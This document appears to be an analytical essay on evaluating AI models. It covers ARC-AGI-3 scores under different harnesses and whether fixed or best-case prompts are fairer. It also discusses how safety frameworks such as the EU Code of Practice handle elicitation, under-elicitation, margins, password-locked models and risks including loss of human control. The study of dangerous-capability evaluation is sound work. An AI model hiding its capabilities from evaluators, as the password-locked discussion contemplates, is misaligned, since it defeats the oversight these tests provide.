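The Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface. It carries notes forward from move to move, and the model decides what to put in them. Astra developed a compact shorthand for these notes. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing.

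The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's provider designed to manage the model's memory. For Astra, one feature preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the other, compaction, replaces earlier material with a summary when the conversation grows long.

Suppose Astra works out on its tenth move that stepping on a red tile opens a door. In the Standard harness, it has to work this out again unless it writes the discovery down. With the adapter, the reasoning behind the discovery is still available on the next move, along with any ideas Astra had already ruled out.

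ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run instead of averaging several, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The difference between the columns is far too large to dismiss for that reason. The adapter also lowered the cost, from $26,000 for the 62.7% run to about $19,000 for the 99.9% run.

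In the bottom row, the score rises from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter. If Astra did no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, so the gain must have come from how it handled the rest of the conversation. This is only an inference, because the published scores are for the two features together.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare across providers because every provider's models face the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The adapter is for a separate test of how well a model plays with the memory features its provider built for it.

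### OpenAI's objection to the official harness

OpenAI had criticised two features of the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

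OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and deploys them this way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. It therefore recommends comparing models with tests that use the same settings. OpenAI benefits from settings that suit its own models, but that doesn't make its reason any weaker.

According to the technology site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The site also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of OpenAI interface that lacked features Claude's interface had. If it had, the shared conditions were less neutral than they seemed.

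According to The Decoder, another reason ARC Prize excluded custom harnesses when it launched the benchmark was to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness apparently supplied a method that worked only for the known game.

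This reason counts less against the adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, states that the two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. They preserve what happened in the game and what the model thought about it, and neither contains a strategy for playing. It is therefore hard to credit the extra 37 points to anyone's knowledge of the games, although people did design the memory system.

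ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols. ARC Prize says to read these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

The comparison with people can also count against the Standard harness, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize could answer that a person's memory is part of the person. The two sides disagree about whether stored reasoning is part of Astra in the same way.

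Publicity for Astra mixed the two kinds of score. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Astra and Sol figures came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning the difference.

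Replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points between those two figures, and then changing the harness accounts for the other 37.2. As in the image experiment, making the changes in the other order could give a different split. Calculating that split would require Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% is not a substitute, because it comes from the public games, which ARC Prize describes as harder.

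### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin's proposal that whatever stays constant across all evaluations may count as part of the model, which they call the fixed-point perspective, applies to harnesses too. If $E$ is the set of evaluations and $F(e)$ is everything that makes up the tested system in evaluation $e$, we can write the proposal as

$$\text{model}=\bigcap_{e\in E}F(e)$$

The symbol $\bigcap$ means that we keep only what all the evaluations have in common. The answer for Astra depends on which evaluations we put in $E$:

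| Evaluations in $E$ | What stays constant | What 62.7% measures | What 99.9% measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ARC Prize's tests of Astra | The network | The network with little help for its memory | The network with more help |
| Tests in the Standard harness only | The network and the Standard harness | The model | A different system |
| Tests under the settings OpenAI deploys | The network, retained reasoning and compaction | A system with parts missing | The model |

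Harding and Sharadin themselves choose the core function alone, which matches the first row. They require success under only some conditions, so on their view the 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do, and the 62.7% shows how it performs under less favourable conditions.

Oddly, the proposal implies that the Standard harness would have counted as part of Astra if ARC Prize had never used another. Running a second harness moved Astra's boundary, although nothing in the network changed. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they regard the boundary as largely a convention, to be chosen for its usefulness in evaluation. But then their proposal cannot settle the dispute between ARC Prize and OpenAI, who disagree about which evaluations are useful.

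OpenAI's point about training doesn't settle it either. Harding and Sharadin reject a similar argument about tokenizers. They leave the tokenizer out of the model, even though developers train a network with one particular tokenizer, because evaluators sometimes vary how they cut up the text. They cite a study by Mirchandani and colleagues in which doing so improved results on an earlier set of puzzles by François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. By the same logic, retained reasoning can be a background condition even though OpenAI trained Astra with it.

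Harding and Sharadin add that when the surrounding software is especially complex, for instance when it chains many model calls together, it seems appropriate to treat the result as a new model. Two memory settings hardly seem complex enough, but Harding and Sharadin don't say how complex the software must be.

Their rule is that claims about a particular deployment may vary only what users control. This supports using the adapter score for people who use Astra in ChatGPT, and a score closer to the Standard one for a programmer whose software discards the reasoning. But products change. OpenAI announced at the launch that Astra would soon keep searchable notes in Codex by default, so the harness behind the 99.9% score already differed from the one Codex users were about to get.

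### The same prompt or the best prompt

Evaluators had faced the same choice over prompts. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 42 kinds of task. Previously, researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, often under different conditions. To make the scores comparable, the HELM team gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples.

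The team kept these prompts simple because it wanted developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language, without "model-specific incantations". It also hoped that one way of prompting would come to work well for all models.

In 2022, a prompt format that worked for one model could fail with another. An Anthropic model scored 67.3% at answering questions from a given passage with one format, while the same format cut the open model BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge giving worked examples to T0++, a model designed to be used without them. They recommend that developers declare how others should evaluate their models.

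Harding and Sharadin reply that identical conditions don't guarantee equal treatment, because a condition that suits one model may handicap another. They imagine that Kevin, the man who inspects vases for forgeries, has a rival, Elyna, who may be able to inspect them only while humming show tunes. A fair test of their abilities would let her hum. Comparing models fairly likewise means finding the conditions under which each one succeeds most often.

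An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Models A and B each attempt 100 new problems with two prompts, and the table gives the number they solve:

| | Plain question | Question with an instruction to list the facts first |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 66 |
| Model B | 55 | 82 |

If both models get the plain question, A wins by 70 to 55. A's best prompt is the plain question and B's is the instruction, so B wins by 82 to 70 if each gets its best prompt. B would also win if both got the instruction, so the ranking depends on the prompt even when both models get the same one.

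The common prompt answers the question of which model does better for people who prompt in that particular way. Individual best prompts answer the question of which model can do more when the prompter knows what suits it. To choose a model for a mixed group of users, we need to know how many of them use each prompt. If a share $x$ of questions comes with the instruction, the expected scores are

$$A=70-4x,\qquad B=55+27x$$

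B overtakes A when $x$ exceeds $15/31$, or about 48%. If few users would think of the instruction, A serves them better. A company that can build the instruction into its product should choose B.

Testing each model with its best prompt creates a new source of unfairness, because someone has to find that prompt. If B's developer tries a thousand prompts and A's developer tries ten, B may win only because its developer searched longer. Evaluators would need to give each model the same search budget and a held-out test, whether people or prompt optimisers do the searching.

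The Standard harness treats all models alike, as HELM does, but for a different reason. The HELM team wanted to test models as users would prompt them, and that aim favours OpenAI's settings, since ChatGPT users get retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize defends its harness by arguing that a sufficiently general model should manage with its own notes. The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra learns unfamiliar games while deciding for itself what to remember, which is reasonable to measure even if few people use Astra that way.

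Harding and Sharadin's procedure would also require giving Astra's rivals favourable conditions. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test. The score alone does not show whether the harness supplied any strategy. If the figure is correct, Astra's lead of more than 30 points over Opus 5 on the Standard harness disappears when each model has a harness that suits it.

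More models have since scored close to 100%. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, so anyone comparing these scores with Astra's 62.7% or 99.9% needs to know which harness produced each. Even within one harness, gaps of one or two points between single runs are too small to rank the models reliably.

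## The prompter assumed in safety rules

People who want to misuse a model will look for whatever conditions work, so a regulator worried about serious harm is less free to choose test conditions than an evaluator who ranks models. Anyone writing safety rules for advanced models therefore has to make assumptions about who might prompt a model and how well they might do it.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the European Union's AI Act. Every developer that signs its safety and security chapter must assess at least four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

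Signing the code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The chapter's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

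### The skill that evaluators must match

Signatories must test a model before release, and the tests must include elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as technical work "to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" and so measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Because this definition includes both enhancing and measuring capabilities, it leaves unclear whether elicitation adds an ability or reveals one. The word "likely" matters more in practice because it excludes successes that depend on a prompt nobody is likely to find.

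Evaluators must use state-of-the-art techniques, which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond current best practice. These include more computing time per answer, better tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning (further training). Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so on Harding and Sharadin's view, evaluators who use it are testing a different model. Samwald and colleagues avoid this difficulty by counting a model that has been fine-tuned or given different tools as a version of the same model.

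They then set two minimum standards:

1. Evaluators must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario.
2. Evaluators must match the context in which people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools and surrounding software.

The expected context includes products that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes software already used with similar models, if the developer knows about it and cannot rule out that its own model will be used similarly. If a developer were testing Astra for one of these risks, testing it in a harness that discarded its reasoning would not be enough, because ChatGPT preserves that reasoning. The expected context could also include a powerful harness built by another company.

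The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would indicate this. The team needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find faults that make the model look weaker than it is. It also needs access to the version with the fewest safety measures, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In most cases, qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well.

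The developer must then tell the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use this information to judge what kind of prompters the evaluators were.

### What two developers and METR assume

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, includes a threshold for AI research. In the policy's record of changes, Anthropic explains that a model reaches this threshold if it doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. This wording doesn't mention a prompter, but it implies very capable ones, because the people best placed to speed up the whole field are AI researchers with large budgets.

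OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. In either case, the person using the model contributes almost nothing. Evaluators may still have to work hard to build the software that lets the model act alone, so a test for this threshold can involve a skilled prompter who sets up the system and an unskilled one who states the goal.

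METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work without supervision, has published examples for others to adapt. In a protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous systems, METR (2024) tried not to be "overly conservative" by treating every imaginable success as a danger. In a later example of a company framework based on the EU's code, METR (2025) calls for safety margins and for state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model.

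| Text | Prompter it assumes |
|---|---|
| Samwald and colleagues, on systemic risks | A skilled evaluator, at least as good as the relevant misuse actors |
| Anthropic, on AI research | AI researchers with large resources (implied) |
| OpenAI, on Critical cyberattacks | A user who supplies at most a goal, with a system that others may have built |
| METR, example company framework | An evaluator using state-of-the-art techniques, with a margin for what the evaluator misses |

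None of these standards assumes that the prompter is an ordinary user. A developer that tested a model with a few hundred members of the public, as Bean and colleagues did, would learn something about the public's risk of getting bad advice, but little about what a determined group could do with the model.

### Why "cannot" needs more prompters than "is useful"

When Mandelkern and colleagues analysed what an elevator can carry, they required success for a suitable proportion of normal operators. That fits a claim about usefulness, since a product that works for only one customer in a million is not much use. For a serious harm, one successful person may be enough. If $C$ is the class of prompters that count and $\mathcal{A}_r$ is the set of options available to prompter $r$, the claim that model $M$ can do something dangerous, $X$, is then

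$$\exists r\in C\ \ \exists A\in\mathcal{A}_r:\ r \text{ gets } M \text{ to do } X \text{ by trying } A$$

A ruling-out claim is the negation of this:

$$\forall r\in C\ \ \forall A\in\mathcal{A}_r:\ r \text{ does not get } M \text{ to do } X \text{ by trying } A$$

A single success proves the first claim, but the second has to hold for everyone in $C$ and everything they might try. If the second claim holds for specialists and ordinary users together, it holds for ordinary users alone, but we learn little about specialists by testing ordinary users. So a developer that wants to rule out a danger has to consider the most capable people who might plausibly try to cause it.

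An example shows how the purpose changes the verdict. Suppose a model looks for security flaws in software, which helps the software's owner but is dangerous if an attacker uses the model. The numbers are made up, and the optimiser's prompt has passed a held-out test.

| Who chooses the prompt | Successful attempts (invented) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 5% |
| Specialists | 40% |
| A prompt optimiser | 75% |

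A magazine that advises people with small websites should use the 5% figure and tell them not to rely on the model. Even if one reader in a hundred were a specialist, the average would rise only to 5.35%.

**Hiring the model for a job.** A software company can choose its prompter. Suppose a person charges £20 to find a flaw, and an attempt with the model costs £4, including the time to check the result. If the model fails, the company pays the person as well. With a success rate of $p$, the expected cost per flaw is

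$$4+20(1-p)$$

This comes to £23 with ordinary users, £16 with specialists and £9 with the optimiser's prompt. Trying the model first is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 20%, so the company should use the model only if it has specialists or the optimiser's prompt. That prompt saves £7 per flaw compared with specialists, so if the search for it costs £2,100, the search pays for itself after 300 flaws.

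Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards if the model can succeed on at least 60% of attempts at a dangerous task. The 75% success rate found by the search exceeds this threshold, so the developer can't rule out the danger if attackers could run a similar search. An evaluator who tested only with specialists would have wrongly cleared the model.

Even at a 5% success rate, an ordinary user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success ($1-0.95^{20}$). This matters if she can tell which attempt worked and failing does her little harm. A danger threshold should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the prompter. Some developers already report results this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reports with the EU standard, mentions "pass@5" results, where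 a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds. Five independent attempts would raise the invented success rates of 5%, 40% and 75% to 23%, 92% and 99.9%.

### Ruling out by a margin

Evaluators can't try everything, so they usually rule a danger out by leaving room for what they missed. If $\hat{p}$ is the success rate they measured, $g$ is the most that a better prompter could plausibly add, and $T$ is the threshold, they can rule the danger out when

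$$\hat{p}+g<T$$

In the invented example, evaluators who got 40% with specialists and allowed 10 points for better prompting would have estimated 50%. They would have cleared the model because that is below the 60% threshold, even though the optimiser added 35 points.

Signatories must include a safety margin of this kind when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues say the margin should account for under-elicitation and for how accurate similar past assessments were. But a margin based on the average gain from better prompts can be far too small for a particular task. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, gained more than twice as much from GEPA on HotpotQA as it did on average.

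Anthropic has relied on a margin in practice. In October 2024, it disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team corrected that assessment in a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), a LessWrong forum post. The employee wrote that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

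That argument is reasonable for a weak model but gets harder to make as models approach a threshold. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it determined that they did not reach the High level, one below Critical, in any of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that on preliminary evidence it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and in September it classified the model as Critical. Anthropic determined in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

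The evidence may not show whether a model can do something, so a developer that says "we cannot rule it out" is not saying that the model can. The developer then has to decide what to do before it knows. Taking precautions is sensible when wrongly concluding that the model can't do it could lead to many deaths. Precautions would be excessive for a company that only wants to know whether a model can sort its invoices.

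### Limits on the best realistic prompter

Samwald and colleagues' standard in effect assumes the best prompter who might realistically want to do harm. "Realistically" has to set an upper limit, because for any computable task, some prompt will get a model like Qiu and colleagues' $\Gamma$ to do it. Evaluators need to limit what the prompter knows, how long she can work and how much she can spend.

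The prompter's knowledge is the hardest thing to limit. A person who already has a complete plan for an attack can put it in the prompt, and the model's success is then little evidence of how much danger it adds. But excluding all experts would be wrong too. Samwald and colleagues write that a model could increase the risk from weapons or cyberattacks by lowering the barriers for people who couldn't otherwise do the work, or by increasing the harm that attackers can achieve. The relevant prompter is a novice in the first case and may be an expert in the second. In both, evaluators have to compare what the prompter can do with and without the model.

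The most skilled prompter isn't always the right one for a test to imitate. Hong and colleagues suggest in their laboratory trial that a test in which experts write the questions may overestimate what novices can do. Samwald and colleagues list human trials like this one among the methods developers can use.

The section on elicitation sets no figures for an attacker's time or money. The glossary does describe an attacker with limited resources, but it does so for protecting a company's systems and model weights from intruders. That attacker is roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If evaluators used this description for elicitation in cyber evaluations, they would at least know whose skill to match. Matching the attacker's effort might be expensive, though, because ten people working for four months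 put in about 850 working days, while five evaluators working for 20 business days put in 100. Better access to the model may make up some of the difference, but a short test would need a larger margin.

Whether a prompt optimiser is realistic depends on the task as well as the budget. Many groups could afford a search like GEPA's, but they would also need a way to score each prompt's results. A program can check whether software has crashed. Nobody can cheaply test thousands of recipes for a biological weapon, so an attacker would have much less to guide the search. The invented 75% would be a more realistic standard for finding software flaws than for biology, even if the attackers had the same budget.

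The best prompter may not account for most of the harm, however. Suppose 1,000 ordinary users, ten specialists and one group with an optimiser each make a single attempt. With the invented success rates, the expected numbers of successes are

$$1000\times0.05=50,\qquad 10\times0.40=4,\qquad 1\times0.75=0.75$$

Ordinary users account for over 90% of the successes. If each success did the same damage, ordinary users would be the main concern, and limiting access for the most skilled group would do little to reduce the total harm. Developers who estimate total risk, as Anthropic now does in its Risk Reports, need to estimate how many people in each group will try. Evaluators who test for a single capability threshold can skip this estimate, but they learn only what the most capable prompter could do.

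### When prompters improve after release

Even with these limits, the class of realistic prompters changes as people share prompts that work, build better harnesses and publish better optimisers. Before 2022, few people added "Let's think step by step" to a question, but an evaluator who omits something like it today prompts less well than many users do. A developer can therefore test a model carefully, release it, and later find that the verdict was wrong, or has become wrong, even though the model's weights are the same.

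Samwald and colleagues provide for this by requiring the developer to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would undermine its case for release. The developer must also monitor the model after release, for example by collecting user feedback or watching public forums. It must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version. If it has reason to think its case no longer holds, it must reassess the risks and update its report. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

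Two possible reasons for an update match two ways of describing a late discovery. One is that the model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further training or access to new tools. The other is that the earlier assessment was inaccurate, perhaps because evaluation methods have since improved. A better prompt fits the second description more naturally, which suggests that the model already had the ability and the evaluators missed it. A new tool fits the first, although it too can leave the weights unchanged.

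The best argument that the ability was there all along starts with the password-locked models. If someone guessed the password a year after release, nobody would say the model had learned to program that day. The same seems true of "Let's think step by step". On the objective reading, where an option can count before anyone identifies it, users could have got these results from the start. This view also explains why we would call the original verdict of "cannot" a mistake. If the ability began only when somebody found the prompt, that verdict would have been right even if the evaluator had hardly searched.

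The opposite answer is more convincing when the new prompt contains a method that nobody had at the time of release. In 1968, Dick Fosbury won the Olympic high jump by going over the bar backwards. A jumper ten years earlier might have cleared a greater height with his technique, but it would be odd to say that she was already able to clear it. She had the strength, but nobody around her could have taught her the method. If future methods counted, we would also have to credit today's models with being able to do whatever people may one day explain to them in a prompt, and we could rule out hardly any ability.

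Whether the old "cannot" was false therefore depends on what the new prompt contains. If it only rewords the question, the claim was probably false when the developer made it. If it supplies a new method, the model could already follow such instructions, but no realistic prompter could have obtained the dangerous result, so the developer may have been right about the prompters of that year. Either way, the developer has to act on the discovery, because the people who now have the prompt can do the same harm.

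A developer that offers a model only through its own service can later add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't get every copy back. A claim that a downloadable model lacks an ability therefore has to hold for future prompters as well as those at release, and the developer can only estimate how good future prompters will be.
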